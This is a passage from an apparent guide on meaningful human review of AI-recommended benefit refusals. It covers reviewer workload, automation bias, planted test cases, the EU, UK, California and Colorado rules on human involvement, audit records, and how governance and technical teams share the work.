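The percentages do not apply directly to a benefits office. A caseworker has training, a file to read and several minutes for each case, and should catch more than a tester who glances at one line of code. But the errors are harder to see than a command that deletes a database, because a wrong monthly income of 2,310 looks like any other figure until someone compares it with the payslip. A bad refusal also harms the claimant rather than the caseworker who approved it, whereas a developer who approves a bad command may lose their own work.

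The decline over a long run of approvals probably does transfer, because it depends on how the work is arranged. In both settings, a person approves a series of similar items, most of them fine, and rarely learns about a mistake. At 12 minutes a file, a caseworker who spends six hours a day on reviews would reach a fiftieth refusal on the second day. Anthropic measured the decline only within a session, so it is unknown whether a night's rest restores attention.

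The automated check's 89 per cent does not apply to benefit cases either, because the check could recognise danger from the command and the user's request, whereas a benefit file may contain nothing that shows a figure to be wrong. So the study gives the office no reason to replace its caseworkers with a second AI model. It supports running automatic checks before a person sees the case, so that caseworkers can concentrate on what software cannot settle.

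There are also reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. A claimant may have an explanation that fits no field on the form, and someone has to be able to hear it and act on it. The law may also require a person, regardless of the error rates.

### Time

In the benefits office, reading a file takes ten minutes. Suppose writing down a view and a reason takes two more. Reviewing the 120 daily refusals then takes 24 hours of staff time. A caseworker who also answers calls and attends meetings can perhaps review for six hours a day, so the office needs four caseworkers to review the refusals.

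| Caseworkers at work | Review hours | Minutes per refusal if all 120 go through | Refusals reviewed at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 30 |

Three caseworkers don't have time to read each file. Two must either spend six minutes on each refusal or let 60 refusals join the backlog every day. If 30 of the 120 refusals affect households with children, second signatures take another six hours, which requires a fifth person. These are the numbers needed at work each day, so the office has to employ more people to cover holidays and illness.

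Managers should do this calculation before they buy the system, because the approval records won't show that reviewers are short of time. Managers will notice the shortage only if they let the queue grow or measure how many errors reviewers catch.

Targets can shorten reviews even where staff numbers look adequate. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases that Cigna's nurses had marked for refusal or were unsure about. Day said that she researched guidelines and read patients' records, and so completed fewer cases than many colleagues. In late 2020, she said, her bosses warned her to work faster or risk dismissal. In one request, for a newborn's epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day found and corrected the mistake because she had read the file. This is one doctor's account of her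 employer, but it shows how a speed target penalises a reviewer who examines cases as carefully as a signature implies.

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because their performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

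### Authority and its effect

A caseworker who has time to disagree with the software may still not feel free to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the software's choice, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

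Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes a 2025 study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals took part in experiments on hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system, which had one version designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Missed errors alone therefore don't explain why they failed to correct the unfair system. A benefits office that praises staff for low spending should expect its reviewers to check awards more closely than refusals.

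The fourth premise is the easiest to secure in software, but a weak design can still defeat it. Suppose Ben rejects a draft refusal because the payslip is missing a page. The case returns to "drafted", and another caseworker submits the same draft to Amal, who signs it. Ben's rejection has delayed the case by a day without changing the outcome. The software should attach his reason to the case, show it to the next signer, and require the caseworker to address it in the new draft. The office also needs to track how many rejected drafts end in an award, since a figure near zero would suggest either that reviewers raise only minor points or that nobody acts on their objections.

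### Green's critique

Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that the premises hold often enough to base policy on them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. He argued that all of them have two flaws.

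The first is empirical. Green reviewed studies in which people followed bad advice, and others in which they rejected good advice. London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-score recommendations for release, which raised detention rates, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green found that the usual remedies do little. Explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists after training.

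The second flaw follows from the first. If human oversight does not work but everyone assumes it does, people will accept a bad system. An agency can buy software that it would not trust to decide alone and defend the purchase by pointing to the official who signs off. Green gives the example of Austria's employment service, which praised its algorithm as objective and precise but, when criticized, called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Relying on sign-off also shifts responsibility from the managers who chose the system to the staff who sign.

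One reply is that Green's evidence concerns oversight as organisations usually practise it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, error detection depends on how visible the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work, all of which an organisation can change. They also describe oversight beyond the single case. While caseworkers review individual refusals, a technical team can watch thousands of them for patterns that no single file would reveal, such as too many refusals in one postcode, and compliance staff can order changes to the system. Their framework is a proposal, however, and they accept that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

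Green's own review also includes a counter-example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Oversight can therefore work, but an agency cannot assume from one success that its own will.

A weak review is better than none if the office would have used the system anyway. If caseworkers catch a third of wrong refusals, a third of the affected families keep their money. But a weak review can leave claimants worse off if the promise of human review persuaded the office, or the public, to accept a system with that many errors. Suppose caseworkers working alone would wrongly refuse 4 claims a day, and the new system wrongly recommends refusing 9. A review that catches a third of these leaves 6 wrong refusals a day, 2 more than the caseworkers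 would have made alone.

Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. This addresses the second flaw, because an agency could no longer rely on an untested signature. An office can meet this standard, since it can measure how many errors its signers catch.

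### Changes to the review itself

The evidence for particular design measures is uneven, and each one costs something.

Users rejected 3 per cent of prompts but 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that people think harder about a whole piece of work than about a fragment. The difference is not conclusive, because a plan offers more to disagree with and a user may reject it over a matter of taste. For the office, this would mean asking for one signature on the whole refusal instead of separate clicks for the income figure, the dates and the letter. It would not justify approving fifty refusals together, since each sign-off covers one particular decision.

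The screen should show source documents beside the recommendation, such as the payslip next to the income figure taken from it, and rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than signing it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In the labelling experiment with 2,784 people, participants made fewer corrections when correcting took more effort.

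An AI-written explanation is a poor substitute for the payslip, because it gives the reasons for the system's answer, and a reviewer needs something that could show the answer to be wrong. The EDPS describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. *AI Consilium* summarises another randomised study, in which biased AI recommendations harmed diagnosis even when pictures showed how the AI had reached its answer.

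*Trusting the Tool* also reports that asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. This measure has the most direct support of the four, but it is slow because the caseworker has to work out the case from the file.

Hiding the recommendation is also difficult in the benefits office, because only refusals need a signature. A caseworker who opens a case in the review queue already knows what the system recommended. To hide it, the office would have to mix some proposed awards into the queue. Adding forty awards a day would take eight more hours of review, but caseworkers would also catch claims that the system had wrongly approved. To save time, the office could use the blind, mixed queue for a random tenth of cases and compare the results with ordinary reviews.

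**Planted test cases.** The office can slip invented files with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment and the mammogram study used this method. These tests measure review well, but it is unproven whether they also make reviewers more careful in daily work.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Many organisations look instead at the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. As with hospital alerts, the rate alone is little evidence of how well reviewers catch errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong, one team might override 50 refusals, including 40 of the wrong ones, while another overrides 50 almost at random and catches only 3. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent. If the supplier then improves the system so that only 10 refusals in 1,000 are wrong, a careful team's rate should fall towards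 1 per cent, and a manager who watched only the rate might conclude that the team had stopped reading the recommendations.

A minimum override rate would make things worse, because staff can meet it by rejecting drafts that are correct. Green discusses policies that expect officials to disagree with an algorithm regularly, and argues that if nobody trusts a system without frequent overrides, the remedy is to improve it or stop using it.

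A planted case removes the ambiguity because the office knows the right answer. Suppose the office plants 50 wrong refusals over ten weeks, one each working day, and reviewers catch 40. The estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. A standard 95 per cent interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

> (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

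With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, this gives (0.838 ± 0.117) / 1.077, or about 67 to 89 per cent. The office can rule out that its reviewers catch only half of such errors, but it cannot tell a rate of 70 per cent from one of 85. More cases narrow the range:

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

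The figures are too rough to rank individuals. Fifty cases shared among four caseworkers come to 12 or 13 each, so the difference between catching 9 and catching 11 could easily be luck.

The interval also accounts only for chance, and the choice of planted errors matters as much. If the office plants obvious mistakes, such as a claimant aged 200, reviewers will score well and still miss the subtle ones. The test files should copy errors that the office has found in real appeals, such as another person's income or a letter sent to an old address. They should also include correct refusals, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The recording service must detect every test file and block it from being recorded, so that a missed test never produces a letter or stops a payment.

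Staff should know that the office plants test cases, but not which ones they are. If managers use the results to check whether reviewers have enough time and a usable screen, staff have little reason to resist the tests. It may be most informative to compare the first and last hours of the day. If reviewers catch 24 of 25 planted errors in the morning and 16 of 25 in the late afternoon, the office has a reason to shorten its review shifts that it would not have found by counting signatures.

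## What the law counts as human review and what records must show

If a claimant challenges a refusal, the benefits office may have to show a regulator or court that a person really took part in the decision. Laws differ in what they accept as taking part, and therefore in what the software has to make possible and record. These were the main rules in December 2026:

| Law | The main question | Applies from |
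|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Did software alone make a decision with serious effects? | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Did a person have meaningful involvement? | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Can people oversee a high-risk system, and does it keep logs? | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| California's privacy regulations | Did a reviewer understand the output, analyse it and have power to change the decision? | 1 January 2027 |
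| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Did the output influence the decision? | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended |

### Article 22 and the symbolic reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has such an effect. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

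Two court rulings make it risky for an organisation to rely on the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case.

The first concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the lender usually couldn't explain a score the agency had calculated.

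The ruling dealt with a score that one company supplied to another, but a benefits office that buys recommendations from a supplier is in a similar position. If its caseworkers follow nearly every recommendation, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision. The office would then need evidence of what else the caseworkers relied on, which a list of signatures doesn't provide.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case about Uber drivers who had lost access to their accounts after the company's software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that their involvement was not much more than a purely symbolic act, and treated the decisions as automated. Because the court considered what the staff had contributed, an approval gate alone would not have helped Uber.

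Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. So the software has to give the reviewer the case file as well as the recommendation, and a way to record a different decision.

### The UK's version

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or predict their behaviour.

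The Act allows organisations to automate significant decisions in more situations than before, but keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Decisions about a disability benefit would usually fall within those limits, while decisions about a benefit that depends only on income might not. After a significant automated decision, the organisation must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

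The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act, that human reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. The guidance rules out applying recommendations routinely. Logs can help reveal this by showing whether reviewers ever open anything other than the recommendation.

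### Oversight and logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers how companies build high-risk systems and how deployers use them. A deployer is an organisation, such as the benefits office, that uses an AI system in its own work. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's eligibility for public benefits.

Article 14 requires the developer to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

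For most systems, Article 14 of the AI Act does not require a signature on each decision. An office could comply by having well-placed supervisors watch the system and intervene when it goes wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR might still require the office to involve a person in each case.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. According to an introductory passage in the Act, the system's logs could serve as the record of the two verifications. The software therefore needs a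 separate login for each person, and it would be sensible to hide the first person's answer until the second has given theirs.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, it lists the minimum contents: when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified it. For other high-risk systems, it gives only the purposes the logs must serve, such as finding risks and monitoring how the system works. A supplier could meet these purposes with logs that contain every recommendation but nothing about the caseworker, who may sign off in a different program. The benefits office has to link the logs to the sign-off by storing the recommendation's reference number with it.

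Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

### California's three-part test

California approved its regulations on automated decisions on 23 September 2025, according to Mondaq. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

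Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A business has to meet all three conditions. Suppose a lender's clerk understands credit scores and has the power to approve any loan, but the screen shows only the score. The clerk has no other information to analyse, so the lender fails the second condition. The lender can fix this by putting the application and the bank statements on the same screen.

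These rules do not apply to a business that meets the test. Otherwise, the business must notify people before it uses the technology and, with some exceptions, offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. People can also ask for the output about them and how the business used it. The business can answer only if it has stored the output and a note of what the reviewer did with it.

These rules would not apply to the benefits office. They cover businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and their list of significant decisions does not include public benefits.

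### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's earlier AI law. Its duties depend on whether a system's output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or public benefits. Under the 6 May version, an output does this if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or recommending. An output can meet this definition even when a person makes the final decision.

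The Attorney General adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the rules' central presumption. If the deployer reviews a system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person "before or during the decision-making process", that output counts as having influenced the decision unless the deployer proves otherwise.

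In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

According to Staney, the evidence that can rebut the presumption includes:

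- an independent review of substantial information other than the AI output
- enough time to carry out that review
- the authority to conduct it and knowledge of the subject
- a decision that differed from the output

Hiding the score until the manager has decided might not avoid the presumption if the score determines which applications the manager sees. The bill's definition also covers outputs that constrain or rank, so such a score could still influence the result. The benefits office's refusal queue raises the same problem.

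The last item on the list calls for caution, because agreement in a single case is very weak evidence of rubber-stamping. A long run of agreement is stronger evidence. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, a reviewer who finds every error has about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 100) of agreeing with it 100 times in a row. A deployer should therefore present a reviewer's disagreements over many cases.

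### Objections to the Colorado rules

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October draft on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. That draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation and penalised accurate systems, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer had independently reached the same conclusion.

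Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption applies once the reviewer has seen the output, whether or not they agree with it. Disagreement can now be used to rebut the presumption. This answers the complaint that the draft treated agreement as suspicious, but the presumption now covers more decisions.

It makes sense to put the burden on the deployer because a rejected applicant cannot find out which documents a manager opened, while the employer can easily record this. The consequences are also fairly mild, since the presumption determines only whether the duties to inform people and offer a review apply, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

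AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, pointed out that the draft rules' rebuttal factors assumed a human decision-maker had reviewed the case, whereas in high-volume lending a fixed policy often settles the application. Crenshaw noted that the October draft also accepted consistently applied cut-offs as rebuttal evidence. To rely on a cut-off, a deployer needs a record of which rule settled the case and where its data came from. A benefits office that refuses everyone with an income above 2,200 could cite that limit, but the evidence is weak if the AI system also read the income figure from the payslip.

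Other business groups wanted the rules to cover less. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, argued that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry group, asked the state to exclude loan servicing and debt collection. The adopted rules expressly include both, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

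Businesses also complained that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left little time to prepare, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. The state had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw said that promise would not bind the state later. The complaint about time has some merit, because a company cannot create records of a review after the fact.

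In July, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked the state to close loopholes in the law. At the October hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility", according to EPIC. One apparent loophole is that the bill requires human review after a complaint only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS reported that the adopted rules spell out when a company can decline a request.

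### What is in force in Colorado

SB 26-189 became law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 3 December, Staney described the rules as adopted but not yet final, so deployers should check the official text before building the exact wording into software.

Enforcement is on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. According to Staney, a court order in that case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and deployers generally have 60 days to correct a violation first. The order delays penalties, but a company that waits for the ruling would have two weeks to start keeping records that its staff should have been creating since January.

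It is also unclear whether a public benefits office is a deployer. The bill covers decisions about public benefits but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which does not obviously describe a government agency. A contractor that runs the system for the agency fits the definition more easily.

### Review after a complaint

A sign-off happens before a refusal takes effect, whereas a later review follows a complaint, when the claimant may already have lost money. The software should treat them as separate procedures with separate records, since an earlier signature cannot show that anyone considered the complaint.

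The law connects the two reviews, however. In the EU and the UK, the right to human intervention applies to decisions that software made alone. In California, real human involvement exempts the business from the rules, and in Colorado, a system is no longer covered after a successful rebuttal. An organisation with good evidence of its first review may therefore not owe the person a second one under these laws. An ordinary right of appeal may still apply, and an office should offer a second look anyway, because even a careful reviewer can miss a fact that only the claimant knows.

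The bill's definition of "meaningful human review" is more demanding than many sign-off procedures. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision and the training to conduct the review. They must consider relevant primary evidence, such as a payslip, and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors. Crenshaw described the law as requiring only a trained person with authority to override, which omits the requirements that would do most to prevent reviewers from approving outputs without scrutiny.

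The adopted rules add deadlines, according to Staney. Suppose a deployer in Colorado refuses a claim on 17 June 2027, and the claimant requests a human review on 1 July. If each period runs in calendar days from the event that starts it, the deployer must:

- explain the decision and the system's role in it by 17 July
- confirm the request for review by 11 July
- finish the review by 15 August

A request for more information about the system has its own 15-day deadline. The software should start a timer for each deadline automatically and show staff which deadlines are about to pass.

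A family that has lost its income could go without money for those 45 days. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the draft, proposed protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending. An office could do this by continuing existing payments until the review ends, though it might then have to recover money from claimants who lose.

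Staney also reports that AI "may not assist" in the later review. The software would have to switch off AI summaries, search and drafting for the reviewer, and record that they were off. The reviewer may still need to see the original recommendation, since it is part of the decision under review. Some cases are doubtful, such as a claimant's payslip in Polish that the office would normally translate by machine. Asking a human translator is safer.

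The bill's definition does not require a new reviewer, so the person who signed the refusal could also review it. The benefits office should apply separation of duties by sending the complaint to someone who took no part in the refusal. If that person changes the result, the recording service has to restart the payment as well as update the file.

### What the audit record can prove

An audit record is stored evidence of who decided what, when, and on what information. No single law in the table at the start of this section requires all the fields below, but together the fields cover the evidence an office would need.

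| Field | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signer and role | Who approved the decision, and that they had the training and authority that day | Whether they felt free to disagree |
| Version of model and rule | Which software made the recommendation and which wording of the rule applied | Whether either was right |
| What the screen showed | The draft, evidence and recommendation in front of the signer | Whether the signer read them |
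| Other evidence opened | That the signer looked beyond the recommendation | Whether they compared it with the draft |
| Time available | That the office provided enough hours for the number of cases | How the signer used the time |
| Decision | Whether the signer followed the recommendation | Why they did so |
| Reasons | Which facts the signer gave as grounds | Whether those facts really led to the decision |
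| Later changes | Who corrected or reversed the decision, when and why | Whether other files contain the same mistake |

The software should fill in most of these fields when the reviewer signs. Thornhill likewise asked Colorado for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker actually considered. A caseworker who writes down the reasons only after a complaint arrives may misremember them and has a motive to make the review sound thorough.

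To record "what the screen showed", the office must keep a fixed copy of the content. The hash that ties a signature to a draft can prove that a copy is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost document from it.

The reasons take staff the most effort, and they also help the claimant. Thornhill describes an employer that requires 12 months of relevant experience and rejects someone whose record shows four. An applicant who learns both numbers can check whether the record is missing a job, which they couldn't do if they learned only that the employer considered "employment information".

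Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a notice that cited the deployer's "internal standards or policies" would not have been specific enough, but one that named the applicant's credit score and length of employment would have been. The notice also had to describe the role of any human reviewer. A deployer that sends such a notice needs records to support it, because saying that an employee reviewed the score would mislead the applicant if the employee had only clicked through a list.

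A complete record can still describe a poor review. The benefits office's first draft refusal for the mother of two gave her monthly income as 2,310, though her payslip showed 2,230. Suppose the payslip was in the file when Ben signed, and the log shows that he opened the file, had 12 minutes for the case and wrote "income above limit". The record would be complete even though he missed the error. If he had had to enter the income from the payslip, the software could have compared the two figures and shown him the difference. His entry would also have been better evidence of his review than a log showing that he opened the file.

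Colorado's bill requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after the decision. The AI Act's minimum for logs is six months. An office should base its own retention period on the longest deadline for challenging a decision, and keep old model and rule versions for as long as it keeps records that refer to them.

### Time on screen

Many programs can measure how long a file stays open. This measurement is better evidence that no review took place than that a reviewer thought about the file, though managers may be tempted to use it as proof of thought. Nobody can read a 20-page file in two seconds, so many two-second approvals are strong evidence against the office, much as the average of 1.2 seconds was in the reporting on Cigna.

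A long time between opening a file and signing it proves much less. Ben may open a file at 10:00, answer a phone call and sign at 10:12 without reading anything. Carla may sign after two minutes because she studied the same file the day before, or because she had a paper copy. Ben would look more careful than Carla in the log.

If managers set a minimum review time, the measurement becomes even less reliable. Staff who know that the software rejects approvals made in under five minutes can leave the file open and do something else, and the office then records five-minute reviews that did not happen.

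The Colorado rules, as Staney quotes them, refer to whether the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary". An office can check this without timing each review by comparing the hours on the rota with the number of cases. If the rota left Ben only three minutes for each refusal, that would look inadequate whatever the log of his screen showed.

### The privacy of the reviewers

Evidence about a review is also information about the employee who did it. An office could record every click, capture the screen or track the caseworker's eyes. Each would add a little evidence, but they would also reveal who is slow, who takes long breaks and perhaps who is ill.

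Caseworkers in the EU and the UK have data protection rights too. An employer needs a lawful reason to monitor them and may collect only what is necessary for that purpose. Under the UK regulator's guidance on monitoring workers, employers should use the least intrusive means that achieve their aim.

Close monitoring gives the office more data, but it can also weaken the review and lead to worse decisions. A caseworker who knows that managers study the timings may hurry through a difficult file, or avoid disagreeing with the system because a disagreement takes longer to write up.

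For most purposes, the record of each case needs only a list of the documents the signer opened, the decision and a specific reason for it. The office can leave out keystrokes and screen recordings, calculate the time available from the rota, and let only auditors and complaint reviewers see records about named staff. Managers can use team totals to check whether staff are overloaded. Caseworkers should know what the software records and be able to see their own entries, because they may need them to show that they did their job.

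## How governance and technical teams divide the work

The benefits office needs both a governance team and a technical team to build and maintain its gates, checks and records. The governance team (the legal, compliance, risk and policy staff who own the procedure) knows what each rule is for and who may grant exceptions. The technical team (the designers, engineers and data staff) knows what data exist and the routes a decision can take to the official record.

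### Why neither team can do it alone

Suppose the governance team tries on its own to introduce the second-signature rule for households with children. It writes a clear instruction, someone adds a second signature box to the caseworkers' screen, and everyone considers the work finished. But nobody on the team knows that an overnight import also records refusals, or that staff update most household records only once a year. As a result, some families with children still have their claims refused with only one signature.

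Engineers working alone would make a different mistake. When the number of children is blank in some records, they program the software to read the blank as zero to keep it from stopping with an error. They see this as a technical detail, but it gives less protection to families with incomplete records, and nobody responsible for the procedure has agreed to that. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, whom the EDPS quotes, argues that turning legal rules into code involves "normative and political choices".

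Few people could do both the governance and the technical work. The AI Act's documentation rules require advanced legal and technical knowledge, a combination that *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) describes as rare among both developers and lawyers. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) describes translating regulations into software requirements as still largely manual and prone to error.

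The two groups also find it hard to explain their work to each other. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies deal with fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. More than 120 of the studies found that even staff assigned to this work often lacked the necessary expertise or training. Engineers often had no training in presenting test results to compliance staff, while people from law and ethics struggled to turn policies into instructions engineers could use.

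The review excluded studies that looked only at the public sector. Most of its evidence comes from asking people about their work, with 106 studies using interviews and only two running controlled experiments. It therefore documents the problem well but has little evidence on which remedies work.

### From rule to release

The table shows one way to share the work. "Must agree" means that the next step cannot start without that person's written agreement.

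| Step | Who leads | Who must agree | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rule owner | Head of the office | The person named | Register of rules and owners |
| State the purpose and exceptions | Rule owner | Legal staff | One-page statement of the rule |
| Agree the exact condition | Rule owner | Lead engineer, legal staff | Definitions and a note of each disputed point |
| Choose where the software enforces it | Lead engineer | Rule owner | List of every route to the record |
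| Write example cases | Rule owner | Lead engineer | Cases that must pass and cases that the software must block |
| Test with real users | Designer | Rule owner | Problems found and changes made |
| Approve release | Rule owner | Lead engineer, operations manager | Signed release record |
| Review results | Rule owner | Head of quality | Findings and the date of the next review |

The rule owner should be one person with the authority to decide what the rule means. If several people share the role, an engineer with a question may get conflicting answers or none. Deng and colleagues found that unclear responsibility for documents remained a problem even in companies that had begun to take documentation seriously.

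*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a trial of a similar sequence at an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, drew 14 requirements from the AI Act. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes comparing these with their current work, proposing actions, and ranking the actions by impact and effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos then refined the proposals, agreed a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer, and entered the actions in the developers' existing planning system.

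The developers' reactions depended on whom they thought a requirement would help. They welcomed the logging requirement because they already wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, because they thought these mainly helped auditors. One participant said the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", although Jarvers had simplified the legal language beforehand.

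An office should therefore probably explain a rule's purpose before asking engineers to build it. The study is too small to support much more. It followed the work for only eight weeks, had no comparison group, and took place at a company whose products were not high-risk under the Act. Staff may also have been more positive because a colleague ran the study.

### Starting with the purpose

The head of the benefits office puts Ela, the policy lead, in charge of the second-signature rule. Femi leads the engineers. Ela writes that a wrongful refusal harms children, who cannot challenge it themselves, so a second officer must look for mistakes the first one missed. The only exception is emergency access by a duty manager.

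This statement affects the design. The EDPS describes two ways to have a second person check a decision. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can assess the case without knowing each other's answer. The EDPS notes that separate assessments keep the first judgement from influencing the second. Ela wants Dev to find what Ben missed, so she chooses separate assessments. The software will send the file to both officers and hide each one's answer until both have finished. An engineer given only the requirement "a second officer must sign" would have had no reason to build it this way.

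### A dispute over "a household with children"

Ela and Femi next have to agree on an exact condition. Femi suggests using the number of children in the household record. But staff update that record only at the yearly renewal or when a claimant reports a change, so a baby born in March may not appear until the following January.

They ask two caseworkers to read 200 recent refusals in which the record showed no children. In 12 of them, another document in the file, such as a school letter or a note of a phone call, showed that a child lived in the home. Ten of those 12 were among the 44 cases in which nobody had confirmed the household's members for more than six months.

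In 90 of the office's 120 daily refusals, the record shows no children. Applying the sample to those 90 gives Ela three options, at 12 minutes for each second signature:

| When to require a second signature | Second signatures a day | Staff time a day | Families with children missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record shows a child | 30 | 6 hours | About 5 |
| The record shows a child or is more than six months old | About 50 | 10 hours | About 1 |
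| Every refusal | 120 | 24 hours | None |

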